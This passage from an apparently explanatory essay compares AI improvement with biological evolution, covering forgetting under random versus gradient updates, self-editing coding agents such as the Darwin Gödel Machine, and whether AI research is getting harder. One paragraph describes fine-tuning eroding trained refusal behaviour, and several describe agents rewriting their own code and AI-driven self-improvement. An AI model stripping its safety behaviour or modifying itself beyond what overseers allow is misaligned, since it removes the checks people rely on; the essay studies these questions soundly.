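In Gan and Isola's experiments, the random changes that helped most with one task tended to make the model worse at others, a drawback also seen in pleiotropy. This specialisation was stronger in larger models. Abdi and colleagues saw the damage build up when they used random changes to train a model on Countdown while tracking its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Countdown scores stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its best level.

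Gradient-based training produced a similar gain on Countdown with no such loss. It moved the parameters about a thousandth as far in total and left around 95% of them almost unchanged. Parameter changes that don't affect Countdown may affect other tasks, which would explain why random changes did more damage. The evidence is limited because the researchers tracked only one old ability in one model.

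Gradients are not always so safe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) considers how fine-tuning affects trained safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. In practice, fine-tuning systematically disturbs the few directions on which this behaviour depends more than chance would predict. A move in a random direction among billions would almost never disturb them. A small, targeted change can do more damage than a large random one if it alters parameters that another ability needs.

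Engineers have remedies that organisms lack. They can mix old tasks into the new training, return to a saved version, or keep the original model fixed and train a small add-on for each task. An add-on works much like a duplicated gene. These remedies require computing power and storage, but they can keep pleiotropy in a network from being permanent.

### Changes that have no gradient

A parameter can change by a millionth, but editing a line of code, adding a component or using a different source of training data is a discrete change. Developers usually have to test such changes by experiment, and a full-scale trial can require retraining a large model. But their guesses are far better than random mutations. Programs usually still run after edits proposed by a language model trained on existing software, unlike after Friedberg's random changes to code.

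Parts of an AI system also become harder to change as other parts come to depend on them, as happens with the early parts of embryos. A language model's parameters are adapted to its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so replacing the tokenizer usually requires extensive retraining. Chips and supporting software built for one kind of network likewise make rival designs more expensive to try. But engineers can build a replacement separately and switch over when it works, while every stage in the evolution of an embryo has to produce a living animal.

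In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that searches for improvements without a gradient by editing its own program. Its language model stays the same, and only the surrounding code changes, such as its tools for editing files and checking its work. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on a test of repairing real software and from about 14% to 31% on a second programming test.

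The machine keeps an archive of earlier versions, and even low-scoring ones have some chance of producing the next version. A control that always built on the latest version did worse, as Kauffman would expect on a rugged landscape. Another control, in which a fixed program proposed all the changes, also did worse, which suggests that improvements to the agent's coding helped it find further improvements.

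Later that year, Wenyi Wang, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues reported that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates each version by the results of all its descendants, much as selection among lineages favoured bacteria that could keep switching. It found better agents than the earlier method with less computation. Current performance and evolvability are different properties in software too, but developers can measure both and deliberately select for evolvability. Neither experiment tested whether agents with more code were harder to improve.

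### Progress per year and progress per unit of effort

Progress in AI methods has been fast, whereas it should be slow if complexity had already made AI hard to improve, so the field is clearly not stuck on a low peak. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a given result needs about a sixth as much computation a year later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years.

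Improvements could be getting harder to find even if progress is fast, because research effort may also be growing. Suppose that each year efficiency rises sixfold and research effort triples. In the fifth year, each unit of effort would contribute only 1/81 as much to annual growth as in the first. Effort includes both people and computing power for experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

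Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the return per unit of research effort fell eighteenfold, and the doublings continued only because companies spent much more on research. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

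But the same figures show that progress can accelerate even as returns fall. Suppose AI systems do the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Progress then speeds up if each doubling of effort brings more than one doubling of efficiency, and slows down if it brings less. In Thorstad's example, an eighteenfold rise in effort (about four doublings) accompanied about 21 doublings in transistor counts, or about five for each doubling of effort, so returns could fall a long way before self-improvement stopped accelerating.

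Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes only about ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part could be experiments that need a fixed number of chips. More efficient methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, but experiments on the largest models may still limit the pace.

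Researchers could measure whether AI is getting harder to improve by adapting Lenski's use of frozen bacteria. Companies can save a model with its training code and data, then return to it years later. Researchers could give an old system and a new one to copies of the same AI agent, with the same computing budget and deadline. They could then compare the percentage by which the agents reduce the computation each system needs to reach a given score. The agent's training data would have to end before the older system appeared, so that it couldn't repeat improvements people have published since.

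A smaller gain for the new system could mean that it is more complex, or just that it is closer to the best attainable performance. To separate the two, researchers could also give both systems a new kind of task on which they start out equally poor, as experimenters did when they moved *E. coli* to a nitrogen-poor medium. They could then compare systems that perform equally well but differ in how many of their parts depend on one another. If the more interdependent systems consistently gained less from the same effort, complexity would be the likely cause. Giving the old system to both an older and a newer agent would separately test whether better AI researchers make up for the greater difficulty.
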